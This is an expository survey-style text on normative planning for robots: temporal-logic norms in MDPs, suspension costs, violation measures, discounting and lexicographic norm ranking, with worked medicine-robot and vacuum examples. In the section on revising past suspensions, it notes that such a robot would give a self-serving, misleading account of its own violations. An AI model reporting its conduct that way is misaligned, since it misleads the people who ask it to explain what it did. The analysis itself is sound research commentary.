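The position of the first "min" can reverse the agent's choice, even with the same norms and weights. It comes after the sum over $s'$, so the agent chooses which norms to suspend after seeing the next state. In the original product, norm actions are part of the action itself, so the agent must commit to them beforehand. Under that rule, with $\gamma=0.99$, if the medicine robot at the junction enters the hall and keeps norm A, there is a 0.004 chance that the automaton moves to *broken*, where the cost is the maximum,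 $(1000+2+1)/0.01=100{,}300$. The expected cost is therefore about 400. If the robot suspends norm A in advance, the cost is a certain 1000. Waiting costs about 10, so the robot waits. Under the later equation, it suspends norm A only if a collision happens, so the hall costs about 4 and the robot takes it.

### Deciding again about the past

The original algorithm lets the agent revise past suspensions, but only while it is acting. At every step, the agent works out which past steps are best counted as suspended. It can change only the norm actions it attributes to itself, not where it has been or what it has done.

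For each product state $x$ that is compatible with its physical history, the agent stores $C_t(x)$, the lowest cost of any series of norm actions that would have led there. It then takes its current state to be the one with the lowest value of

$$C_t(x)+\gamma^{t+1}\,\textit{Viol}^*(x)$$

where $\textit{Viol}^*(x)$ is the expected future cost that the planner has already computed. States with no way to an accepting region are not candidates. The agent updates the stored costs from those of the previous step, so the work does not increase as the history gets longer.

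Suppose the medicine robot has just had a collision in the hall. Two states are compatible with its history. In one, it kept norm A and the automaton is in *broken*, which has incurred no penalty so far but cannot lead to an accepting state. In the other, it suspended norm A at the moment of the collision, incurred a penalty of 1000, and the automaton is in *kept*. The agent adopts the second state and continues under the norm that it must not hit anyone. Without this step, an improbable accident would leave it stuck in a product state for which the planner had no useful action to recommend.

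For norms with memory, the benefit is less obvious. Suppose the rule is "always, if a person is near, be slow one step later". A person is near at step 1, nobody is near afterwards, and the brakes fail for the next three steps. If the agent keeps the norm at step 1, the automaton moves to *due*, and the agent has to suspend the norm at steps 2, 3 and 4, for a total penalty of three times the norm's weight. If it instead counts step 1 as suspended, the automaton stays in *free* and the agent incurs the penalty only once. The agent has reason to do this only after the brakes have failed, because at step 1 it expected to brake normally.

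This is convenient for planning but awkward for explanation, because the agent always adopts the account of its past that minimizes the total of past and expected future cost. If asked what it did wrong, the robot with the faulty brakes would report that it had disregarded a person for one step, though the person might find it more relevant that the robot drove on at full speed for three steps.

### Four problems for a vacuum cleaner

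Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a simulated vacuum cleaner in a home with two rooms. A human moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step and, in most of the scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming uses up the battery, which the robot can recharge at a dock. Some messes damage the robot if it vacuums them, and some injure people who walk in. The robot has up to four norms:

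- Keep all rooms clean at all times, with a weight of 1.
- Do not get damaged, with a weight of 200.
- Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured, with a weight of 40,000.
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking, with a weight of 5.

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully obey. If it vacuumed until its battery died, it would have to suspend the norm forever. Instead, it moves between the rooms and cleans for as long as it can, then docks and leaves a room dirty for a while.

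The other three scenarios each involve a choice between norms:

| Scenario | What the robot does | Cost | What it rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Waits for it to evaporate | 2.9701 | Vacuuming it and getting damaged | 200 |
| Broken glass | Vacuums it and gets damaged | 200 | Leaving it for even one step | at least 5001 |
| Broken glass, human on the phone | Interrupts with a warning and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuuming it and getting damaged | 200 |

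The puddle takes three steps to evaporate, so waiting has a cost of $1+0.99+0.99^2=2.9701$. If the human makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot goes and cleans it. The broken glass does not go away, and the robot cannot warn anyone about it. Leaving the glass for one step has a cost of 1 for the dirty room plus $0.125\times 40{,}000=5000$ for the risk that the human walks in. In this calculation, the injury cost applies only if an injury occurs, so the figure agrees with the later equation and not with a commitment made in advance.

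In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who makes no new messes and stays put while on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call is still going on then with probability 0.8. The expected penalty for interrupting is $5\times 0.99\times 0.8=3.96$. The remaining 100 is the penalty for leaving glass on the floor forever.

Most of these decisions would stay the same under large changes to the weights. The robot would still wait for the puddle if damage had a weight of 4 instead of 200, and it would still vacuum the glass if an injury had a weight of 2000 instead of 40,000. The choice during the phone call is closer. The robot would vacuum rather than give the warning if damage to it had a weight of 100, or if the discount factor were 0.995, because a permanently dirty room would then carry a penalty of 200. Whether the robot should leave broken glass on the floor permanently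 thus depends on two numbers that Kasenberg and Scheutz picked by hand. They did not ask people what the robot ought to do, and many would presumably object to leaving the glass there.

The scenarios also make little use of temporal logic. The norms about cleanliness, damage and injury all have the form "always not $p$", where a single state shows whether $p$ is true. The best norm action is therefore to suspend the norm if $p$ is true and keep it otherwise. An ordinary MDP with a penalty of $w$ for every step in which $p$ is true would give the same behavior, without automata or suspension. Only the norm about interrupting contains an "until", and in this scenario it amounts to not talking while the human is talking. The simulations therefore show that weighted penalties produce sensible trade-offs in a small home whose probabilities the robot knows exactly, but they do little to test how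 the method handles norms that depend on the past.

### Where the weights might come from

In the follow-up paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz try to infer the weights from behavior. A demonstrator moves around a three-by-three grid, starting in the bottom-left corner. It should always be in the "good" cell at the top left and never in the "bad" cell, which lies directly between the starting cell and the good one. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the demonstrator in one of the other three directions.

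The route depends on the ratio of the weight for avoiding the bad cell to the weight for being in the good one:

- Below about 1.82, the demonstrator goes straight through the bad cell.
- Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes around through the center.
- Between 9.5 and 14, it takes the long way along the right-hand side, where a failed move cannot put it in the bad cell.
- Above 14, it gives up on the good cell and concentrates on staying away from the bad one.

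The learner is given the candidate formulas but not their weights. It computes each action's violation cost from estimated weights and builds a policy that strongly favors actions with low violation costs. It then adjusts the estimates to bring this policy closer to the observed behavior. To make the task harder, Kasenberg and Scheutz added two false norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell".

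They ran the learner once for each kind of route, with ten demonstrations of ten steps. In the first three cases it reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly and gave the false norms almost no weight. Its estimates of the true norms' weights were less accurate, such as 0.668 and 0.332 when both were actually 0.5. In the fourth case it gave a weight of 0.066 to "never be in the good cell" and chose some wrong actions. That mistake is understandable, since a demonstrator that has given up on the good cell behaves much like one avoiding it.

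An observer cannot, even in principle, infer the exact weights from behavior, because many different weights lead to the same behavior. Someone who watches the medicine robot take the hall can infer only that a collision has a weight below 2000. To narrow this down, they would need to see the robot in other buildings with other probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner might invent new dilemmas and put them to the person whose norms it wants to learn. In their experiment, however, the demonstrator was their own planner, which minimises violation cost by design, and people may not choose that way.

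### Paying a price and risking a fine

Earlier work had also combined norms with MDPs, but for a different kind of agent. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) models a self-interested agent that breaks a norm when it expects to gain more from the violation than it loses through the reaction. The reaction takes away some of the agent's actions or changes the probabilities of their results, rather than imposing a numeric penalty.

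To plan with such reactions, the agent copies its MDP for each norm that it is willing to consider breaking, and changes the copy to represent the world after the sanction. If a violation is detected with probability $P$, the forbidden action leads into the copy with probability $P$ and continues in the original model with probability $1-P$. For norms that the agent will not consider breaking, it deletes the forbidden actions. Ordinary planning on the connected models then determines which violations are worthwhile. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012), in *Using Normative Markov Decision Processes for Evaluating Electronic Contracts*, use a model of this type, the Normative Markov Decision Process, to let an agent estimate the value of a contract and the risk of violating it before signing.

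Suppose the guards in the restricted corridor notice the medicine robot on one trip in ten and lock it up for half an hour. At 2 points per minute of delay, the expected loss is 6, the same as the robot's suspension cost for six minutes of trespassing. The two kinds of agent then behave alike. If the guards go home, the self-interested robot can use the corridor without losing points, whereas the robot with a suspension cost still loses 6. Fagundes and colleagues themselves note that a high degree of impunity is an incentive to break norms. Their model is useful for predicting how selfish agents will respond to enforcement. A designer who wants a robot to respect a rule that nobody enforces has to deduct points for the violation itself.

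### Why the number of norms matters so much

Suspension makes a large product MDP even harder to solve, because the agent must also choose whether to keep or suspend each norm, which doubles the number of actions per norm. If each of $n$ norms has a two-state automaton, the number of states also doubles with every norm. A round of value iteration that considers every action in every state then takes about $4^n$ times as much work as in the original model. This factor is 256 for the vacuum cleaner's four norms, about a million for ten norms, and about a trillion for twenty. Memory also grows exponentially, because the planner has to store a value for every product state. The agent's review of its past has the same problem, since there can be as many possible accounts as combinations of automaton states.

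Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms, and in the follow-up paper they call it impractical for real systems. They suggest looking for heuristics that identify which norms are likely to be relevant.

Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, developed a planner along these lines. It solves one small MDP for the task alone and another for each set of norms that can apply in the same place. While acting, the robot looks up the policy for the currently active norms. In 50 random trials, they compared this modular planner with their own full model, which contains all the norms. The full model's computing time grew exponentially, and with more than 20 norms they could not solve it on a machine with 128 GB of memory. The modular planner's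 computing time grows polynomially with the number of norms if only a limited number of them can interact, but it is no better than the full model if they all can.

The saving can also make the agent's behavior worse. In a simulated road network, the car drove toward a highway whose direction rule was missing from its current policy, and then had to loop back to another highway. In the worst case, two policies can send a robot back and forth between the same two places forever. The planner therefore checks for loops and, when it finds one, switches to a policy that accounts for all the norms involved. On average, the modular planner earned somewhat less reward than the full model.

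Krishnamoorthy and colleagues attach penalties to states and actions instead of using automata, so their shortcut does not carry over directly to norms with memory. Suppose the medicine robot may enter a ward only after disinfection. This rule applies at the ward door, but a planner that loads it only there has no record of whether the robot went through disinfection, so tracking has to start well before the robot reaches the door.

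## Measuring how much a norm is violated over time

A suspension cost measures a violation by the number of time steps the agent has to leave out for the norm to hold. One could instead count separate incidents, or measure how far the agent exceeded a limit or how much of a task it left undone. These measures can differ on which of two runs is worse, so the choice of measure can change what the agent does even if all the weights stay the same.

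### Two runs that break the same norm

Suppose the medicine robot must always stay at least one metre from people. In run A, it follows a nurse slightly too closely for four steps. In run B, it brushes past one person and later passes another at 60 centimetres. The distances to the nearest person, in metres, are invented:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
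| Run A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Run B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Smaller violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm broken or not | broken | broken | tie |
| Separate violations | 1 | 2 | A |
| Steps in violation | 4 | 2 | B |
| Steps to delete for the run to comply | 4 | 2 | B |
| Steps to change for the run to comply | 4 | 2 | B |
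| Distance to an accepting automaton state | out of reach | out of reach | tie |
| Numerical margin | −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1 | −0.8 | A |

The last row comes from signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic in which the basic statements compare numbers, such as "distance is at least 1". For an "always" norm, the margin (or robustness) is the smallest value that distance minus 1 takes during the run. Run A's closest approach was 0.9 metres, so its margin is −0.1, and Run B's was 0.2 metres, so its margin is −0.8. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, cite work by Fainekos and Pappas and by Donzé and Maler on this kind of robustness, and note that it requires continuous-valued signals. "Stay out of the restricted corridor" has no such signal unless a designer invents one. The margin also ignores duration, so a robot that spent all eight steps at 0.2 metres would also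 score −0.8.

Which run is worse depends on what the norm is for. If the hospital wants to limit infection, time spent close to people matters and run A is worse. If it wants to prevent collisions, the closest approach matters and run B is worse. The formula is the same in both cases, so the designer has to account for the norm's purpose by choosing a measure.

A planner can also count violations across norms at a single moment. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, counts the violations that each action causes in each state, because an earlier version of the method could not determine which of two non-compliant actions was more compliant. The count must reflect how norms combine. If one rule forbids violating patient privacy and, under another, opening file X counts as violating it, neither rule alone forbids opening the file, so a reasoner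 must apply both to detect the violation.

### Deleting steps and changing them

The number of deleted steps can differ from the number of steps in violation when a norm has memory, as in the case of the faulty brakes. Suppose the robot must keep its box locked from loading until arrival. It loads the box at step 2, leaves it unlocked from step 3 to step 6, and arrives with it locked at step 7. The robot is in violation for four steps, but deleting step 2 alone makes the run comply, because without the loading the duty never begins. The number of deleted steps is therefore the same whether the box is left unlocked for a minute or an hour.

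Deletion has the opposite problem with tasks. If the robot never went to the kitchen, no deletion can produce a visit there. One can instead ask how many steps would have to be different, and let the user price each kind of change. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, proposed a measure based on such prices, and Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, extended it to MDPs. The distance of a run $w$ from satisfying a formula $\varphi$ is

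$$\textit{dist}(w,\varphi)=\min_{v}\sum_i c(w_i,v_i)$$

Here $v$ ranges over the sequences of the same length that satisfy $\varphi$, and $c(w_i,v_i)$ is the penalty for counting the actual label $w_i$ as $v_i$. In the box example, a designer can set a very high penalty for counting a loading step as anything else. The repair with the lowest penalty then counts the four unlocked steps as locked.

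In Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's example, a home robot has to carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or entering the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in broken dishes. The user sets a penalty of 1 for counting the bedroom as the common room and 10 for counting another room as the kitchen. Going through the bedroom then succeeds with probability 1 and incurs a penalty of 1. Staying in the common room also counts as success with probability 1, but incurs a penalty of 10 because the common room is counted as the kitchen.

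Their planner reports the probability of success and the expected cost separately. It computes the Pareto curve, the set of combinations where neither number can improve unless the other gets worse, and the user picks a point on it. For instance, a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the direct way and the bedroom has a 0.8 chance of success at an expected cost of 0.5.

In a larger simulation, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to visit three regions in order and avoid obstacles:

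| Probability of success | Expected distance from the original task | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | Attempts the task as stated |
| 0.88 | 1.9 | Leaves out the region that is hardest to reach |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | Also stops early where a collision is likely |
| 1 | 5.7 | Stays where it started |

The last row shows how much a relaxed task can differ from the original. The robot is certain to succeed because it counts its starting position as all three regions. The probability of success is therefore informative only when read together with the cost.

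The construction also avoids a problem with norm suspension, in which a robot that must commit to suspending a norm before it moves will choose to wait. In Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's product MDP, each action specifies a substitution for every possible outcome, so the robot is penalized only for the outcome that occurs, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) also combines the task's automaton with a weighted automaton that describes the relaxations a user permits, and searches the result for a path.

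### Getting as far as possible with a task

*Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) presents a method that does not require users to specify numerically how bad each violation is. It applies to co-safe formulas, such as "visit these three rooms", which a finite run can satisfy regardless of what happens afterwards. If a closed door blocks one room and makes the whole task impossible, the robot should still visit the others.

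The method measures how far each automaton state $q$ is from an accepting state:

$$d(q)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is accepting}\\ \min_{q'}\big\{d(q')+1/|\delta_{q,q'}|\big\} & \text{if an accepting state is reachable}\\ |Q| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $q'$ ranges over the successors of $q$, $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ is the number of labels that take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$, and $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states. Lacerda and colleagues divide by the number of labels because they assume that a transition with more labels is easier to bring about. Progress from $q$ to $q'$ is the reduction in distance, $d(q)-d(q')$, or zero if the distance does not fall. It is also zero if the automaton can return from $q'$ to $q$, since a robot could otherwise accumulate progress forever by switching the automaton back and forth between the two states.

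Suppose the medicine robot has to visit three wards in any order. There are eight possible labels, one for each subset of the wards. With one ward left, four labels contain it, so the distance is 1/4. With two left, two labels contain both, so the distance is 1/2. With all three left, only one label contains them all, so the distance is 1. Visiting the first ward therefore reduces the distance by 0.5, while visiting each of the other two reduces it by 0.25, although the wards are interchangeable in the task. This happens because the formula counts labels in which the robot is in several wards at once, which is impossible.

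The quirk can affect decisions. Suppose one ward is closed, and the robot can either visit one of the others for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of visiting both or neither. It visits one ward on average either way, but its expected progress is 0.5 for the certain visit and 0.375 for the gamble.

The planner optimises three quantities in order:

1. It finds the highest probability $p$ of completing the task.
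2. Among policies that achieve $p$, it finds the highest expected progress $r$.
3. Among policies that achieve both $p$ and $r$, it minimises the expected cost, such as travel time.

The order matters because the objectives conflict. The lowest-cost policy may be to make the task impossible as soon as possible, so that the robot can stop. A policy that maximises progress may have no chance of finishing the task, even if it usually comes close. To keep the expected cost finite, the planner removes the part of the product MDP where no more progress is possible and stops counting cost when the robot reaches it.

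Lacerda and colleagues tested the method on a model of a six-room office, without a physical robot. The robot had to visit three rooms and never enter a spot where it would block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. The direct route out of the starting area led to the forbidden spot with probability 0.2, so the policy took a detour. When the robot met a closed door, it went on to the nearest unvisited room.

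The probability of completing the task was 0.729, the chance that all three doors are open. The expected time was 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because the robot has fewer rooms to visit. The planner separates the times for successful and failed runs by removing the states from which success is impossible and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

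Computing the policy took about nine minutes on a trimmed product with 21,222 states, and nearly all of that time went to the second and third objectives. Lacerda and colleagues considered this too slow for such a small model. Their follow-up paper, *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, proposed a new procedure for optimising the three objectives in the same order.

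### Why progress does not suit prohibitions

A robot that has visited two of three rooms has done part of its task, and the rest is still worth doing. A prohibition can't be partly completed in this way, because the robot has nothing to complete before breaking it and can't reach an accepting state afterwards.

The office example contains such a prohibition. Each room has a formula that means "do not enter the forbidden spot until you have visited this room". If the robot enters the spot before visiting every room, the distance jumps to its maximum and no further progress is possible. The robot then gains nothing by visiting the remaining rooms or by moving away from the fire exit, and its score is the same whether it stays in front of the exit for a second or an hour.

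Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore consider closeness to an accepting state better suited to motion planning than to balancing conflicting norms. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska go further, saying that the measure suits only tasks that involve visiting several places in any order, and that it produces undesirable behavior for other specifications. A designer could measure the delivery by progress and the prohibitions by the number of violating steps, but would then need an exchange rate or a ranking between the two measures.

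### Truth values between true and false

Another approach builds degrees into the logic itself. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, give each formula a value between 0 and 1 and let the value of "eventually" fall as the wait gets longer. A discounting function $\eta$ gives the weight of an event $i$ steps away. It decreases at every step and tends to 0, as $0.9^i$ does. The discounted version of "until" has the value

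$$[\![\pi,\varphi\,U_\eta\,\psi]\!]=\sup_{i\ge 0}\min\Big\{\eta(i)\,[\![\pi^i,\psi]\!],\;\min_{0\le j<i}\eta(j)\,[\![\pi^j,\varphi]\!]\Big\}$$

where $\pi^i$ is the run from step $i$ on. The other two operators follow from this. "Eventually $p$" has the value $\eta(i)$ if $p$ first becomes true after $i$ steps. "Always $p$" has the value $1-\eta(i)$ if $p$ first fails after $i$ steps, and 1 if it never fails.

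With $\eta(i)=0.9^i$, a delivery after ten steps has a value of 0.35, and one after twenty steps 0.12. If the robot has its first collision after ten steps, "always no collision" has a value of 0.65. A second collision would not lower this value, because the first has the larger weight. Almagor and colleagues describe this as discounting without accumulation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost, by contrast, increases with each further collision.

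The logic also gives a whole system the lowest value of any of its possible runs. The medicine robot's hall would therefore score the same whether the chance of a collision was 0.004 or 0.4. So the logic is useful for guaranteeing a minimum quality, but it cannot by itself weigh risks.

Almagor and colleagues prove that, with exponential discounting, checking whether a system reaches a given value has no higher complexity than ordinary LTL model checking. A designer can also multiply a formula's value by a constant without increasing the complexity. Adding an operator that averages two values, which would be a natural way to compromise between norms, makes some problems undecidable. This undecidability result does not apply to planners that add up costs outside the logic.

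Numerical values also complicate the policy. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* constructs policies that achieve the best possible value of a formula.

In this 2026 paper, the agent handles an "until" formula by following one policy up to a computed switching time and another afterwards, so the right action may depend on the history as well as the current state.

Tabuada and Neider avoid numbers that a designer has to supply. Their robust LTL keeps the syntax of LTL but uses five truth values, one for true and four for different degrees of false. For "always $p$", the value is a string of four digits that record whether $Gp$, $FGp$, $GFp$ and $Fp$ are true, in that order:

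| Value of "always $p$" | What happens to $p$ | Robot that should stay out of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | Holds at every step | Never enters |
| 0111 | Fails at only finitely many steps | Enters for a while, then stays out for good |
| 0011 | Holds and fails infinitely often | Keeps entering and leaving |
| 0001 | Holds at only finitely many steps, but at least one | Eventually stays inside for good |
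| 0000 | Never holds | Is inside from the start and never leaves |

Robust LTL is mainly meant to handle conditional requirements. Suppose the specification is "if staff always keep the hall clear, the robot is always on time". In ordinary LTL, a single blockage makes the condition false, and the robot satisfies the specification even if it is always late. In robust LTL, an implication is fully true only if the value of its second part is at least as high as that of the first. So if staff block the hall finitely often, the robot may be late only finitely often.

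*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the five values to statements about probability. In one example, if $a$ always holds with probability at least 0.9, then $g$ must always hold with probability at least 0.95. If $a$ instead holds at all but finitely many steps with probability at least 0.9, then $g$ must hold at all but finitely many steps with probability at least 0.95.

The five values are too coarse for most norm conflicts. A run with one collision and a run with a thousand both have the value 0111 if the collisions eventually stop. Tabuada and Neider show that formulas built from "always" and "eventually" alone cannot distinguish such runs. Their logic also gives the same value to a run that breaks one of two norms in this way and a run that breaks both. If runs A and B continue without further violations, they tie under robust LTL, and also under discounted "always"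 because both first break the norm at step 2.

### Adding up violations over time

Without discounting, violations that never stop can add up to infinity. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that a planner needs a meaningful way to assign a cost to an infinite strategy. Discounting, stopping after a fixed number of steps and averaging are three ways to do this, but they can lead the agent to choose different actions.

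If each step lasts a minute and the discount factor is 0.99, a collision 458 minutes from now has a weight of about 10, roughly the same as a five-minute delay starting now. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves say it is debatable whether discounting future wrongs is valid.

Their case of the broken glass shows how much can depend on it. The vacuum cleaner can pick up the glass and get damaged, at a cost of 200, or warn the human and leave the glass on the floor forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the second option costs

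$$5\times 0.8\,\gamma+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=4\gamma+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Kasenberg and Scheutz report the result only for $\gamma=0.99$. The other rows below are new arithmetic with their formula and are not in their paper:

| Discount factor | Steps until a violation counts half | Cost of warning and leaving the glass | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | 53.92 | Warn |
| 0.99 | 69 | 103.96 | Warn |
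| 0.995 | 138 | 203.98 | Vacuum |
| 0.999 | 693 | about 1004 | Vacuum |

The decision changes at $\gamma \approx 0.9949$, where the discounted total for leaving the glass equals 200. The glass, the human and the norms are the same in the second and third rows. Even the length of a time step can change the decision. Suppose a designer halves each step and changes the discount factor to $\sqrt{0.99}\approx 0.995$ to keep the same discount rate in real time. If each dirty step still has a weight of 1 and the damage still counts once, the total for leaving the glass rises above 200, and the robot vacuums. To preserve the original decision, the designer must also halve the weight of a dirty step.

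Discounting is easier to justify when it represents a chance that the situation will end. Discounting violations by a factor of 0.99 per step gives the same expected total as not discounting them and assuming a 1% chance at each step that they stop for good. If someone is likely to sweep up the glass, a planner should take that into account. But a designer can estimate this chance for the household, and it may differ for dirt, damage and injuries.

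With a finite horizon, the planner adds up costs without discounting for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything later. The cost of leaving the glass is then 4 plus 1 for each step, so the robot warns the human if it plans fewer than 196 steps ahead and vacuums if it plans more. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect this method to be similarly short-sighted. It causes less trouble for a task with a natural end, such as a delivery round. Lacerda and colleagues also add up costs without discounting, since they stop counting when no more progress is possible. They argue that discounting would leave the result without a well-defined meaning. Without discounting, the result can be an expected time, such as 11.8 minutes, which a user can check with a clock.

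The long-run average divides the total cost by the number of steps as that number grows without limit. Leaving the glass has an average cost of 1 per step, while vacuuming it has an average cost of 0, so the robot vacuums no matter how heavily the designer weights damage. But any single event also has an average cost of 0, so a robot that let the human step on the glass once and then cleaned it up would score as well as one that cleaned it up immediately. Kasenberg and Scheutz list the average as an alternative to discounting but point out that temporary violations would not matter under it.

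An average is more useful for a norm about proportions, such as spending no more than a tenth of the time in the corridor. *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (2026) describes a planner for objectives of this kind. The planner looks for a route that satisfies an LTL formula, stays within a cost limit and keeps the long-run proportion of visits within a chosen tolerance of a target. The route is an opening stretch followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever. The model is a weighted transition system, not an MDP, so the planner does not have to account for chance.

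Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a hybrid of these methods may be valuable, but leave it for future work. The simplest hybrid would compare long-run averages first and break ties by the total severity of temporary violations. In the home with the broken glass, this would rank a permanently dusty room as worse than any single injury, so a workable hybrid would have to weigh lasting violations against temporary ones.

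## Ranking norms so that graver ones come first

Weighting norms requires an exchange rate between them. If a collision has weight 1000 and a minute of delay has weight 2, the medicine robot treats one collision as equal to 500 minutes of delay. Many people would refuse to name any such figure, but they may still be sure that collisions matter more than delay. A planner can use that judgment directly by comparing policies on the graver norm first and using the other norm only to break ties.

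Kasenberg and Scheutz sketched something like this in 2018. If two obligations conflict and $\psi$ is stronger than $\varphi$, their principle permits the agent to leave $\varphi$ undone:

$$\textit{Conflict}(\varphi,\psi)\wedge(O\varphi<O\psi)\rightarrow P\neg\varphi$$

Lexicographic ordering gives no answer when two norms are equally strong or cannot be compared, so they proposed weights within each class of equals. But their planner used only weights, and they left lexicographic ordering for future work.

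### One rank at a time

Suppose a designer sorts the norms into ranks $1,\dots,k$, with the gravest in rank 1. Let $R_i$ be the set of norms in rank $i$. The expected violation cost of that rank under policy $\pi$ is

$$C_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{j\in R_i}w_j\,\tilde a_{j,t}\Big]$$

This is the earlier violation cost, split up by rank. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all policies. The lexicographic objective keeps the policies with the lowest cost for rank 1, then the best of those for rank 2, and so on:

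$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\;:\;C_i(\pi)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}C_i(\pi')\Big\}$$

Every policy in $\Pi_k$ is optimal. Weights still settle conflicts inside a rank, but no weight carries over from one rank to another.

A planner cannot list all the policies, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. It can prune actions in the product MDP instead:

1. Start with every action that leaves an accepting region within reach.
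2. For each product state $x$ and action $a$, compute $Q_1(x,a)$, the lowest expected rank-1 cost of taking $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.
3. In each state, delete every action whose $Q_1$ is above the lowest value there.
4. Repeat for rank 2 with the actions that remain, then for rank 3, down to rank $k$.

With discounting, every policy that uses only the surviving actions has the lowest possible rank-1 cost, so later rounds cannot raise that cost. Each state also keeps at least one action, since some action always attains the minimum. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that a finite MDP with discounted, lexicographically ordered rewards, like an ordinary MDP, always has a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and is optimal from every starting state.

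Without discounting, pruning can fail. Suppose the top objective is to maximise the probability of ever delivering the medicine. Staying in the dock for another minute does not change that probability, so "stay" remains allowed after the first round. If the next objective is to minimise time in the restricted corridor, the agent can then choose "stay" at every step and never deliver the medicine. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-stage technique for certain pairs of undiscounted objectives, such as reaching a target with the highest possible probability and then minimising the expected number of steps.

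For the medicine robot's three options, the order of the norms decides everything:

| Ranking, gravest first | Left after the top norm | Left after the second norm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| A, C, B | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| B, A, C | Corridor, Hall | Corridor | Corridor |
| B, C, A | Corridor, Hall | Hall | Hall |
| C, A, B | Wait, Hall | Wait | Wait |
| C, B, A | Wait, Hall | Hall | Hall |

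With norm A on top, the order of B and C makes no difference, because the three options differ in expected collisions and comparing them on A leaves only one. When outcomes depend on chance, two policies rarely tie exactly, so a strict ranking can amount to obeying the top norm alone. The robot would then wait even if the corridor's chance of a collision were one in a billion.

### A planner with priorities and weights

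Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, built the mixture that the 2018 paper had only proposed. Each norm has a priority $z_i$, a whole number that is higher for graver norms, and a weight $w_i$. The agent never breaks a norm of higher priority to keep norms of lower priority, however many there are. Among norms of equal priority, it compares total weights. If it can keep either $\varphi_1$ or both $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$, all of equal priority, it keeps $\varphi_1$ only if $w_1>w_2+w_3$.

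The planner accepts only co-safe formulas, such as "eventually deliver the medicine", and safe formulas, such as "never hit a person", which a finite run can permanently violate. Ordinary finite automata can track both kinds, so the planner needs no Rabin pairs or accepting end components. However, a designer can no longer write formulas such as "visit the pharmacy again and again".

A run scores 1 for each co-safe formula it has satisfied, −1 for each safe formula it has broken and 0 for every other formula. To compare two policies, the agent adds up their weighted expected scores within each priority and prefers the policy with the higher total at the highest priority where the totals differ. Kasenberg and colleagues turn this into a planning problem by rewarding each transition with the change in the scores. These changes add up to the final scores, so value iteration can handle them without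 discounting. The agent no longer has norm actions to choose, so its set of actions does not double with every norm.

Their example is a robot that shops for its owner. It has a goal, to leave the store holding the object, and a prohibition on leaving with an object it has not bought:

$$F(\textit{leftStore}\wedge\textit{holding})\qquad\quad G\,\neg(\textit{leftStore}\wedge\textit{holding}\wedge\neg\textit{bought})$$

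Both formulas have a weight of 1, and the prohibition has the higher priority. If the robot has enough money, it picks up the object, buys it and leaves. If not, it leaves with nothing. If the two formulas had the same priority, stealing would score $1-1=0$, the same as leaving with nothing, so the planner would not rank leaving above stealing.

Under the simpler score, a broken formula stays at −1 no matter how often or how long the agent breaks it, so this planner, unlike the 2018 one, gives the medicine robot no reason to avoid a second collision. Ranking norms doesn't require this score, and a designer could keep the suspension costs of the 2018 planner and rank those.

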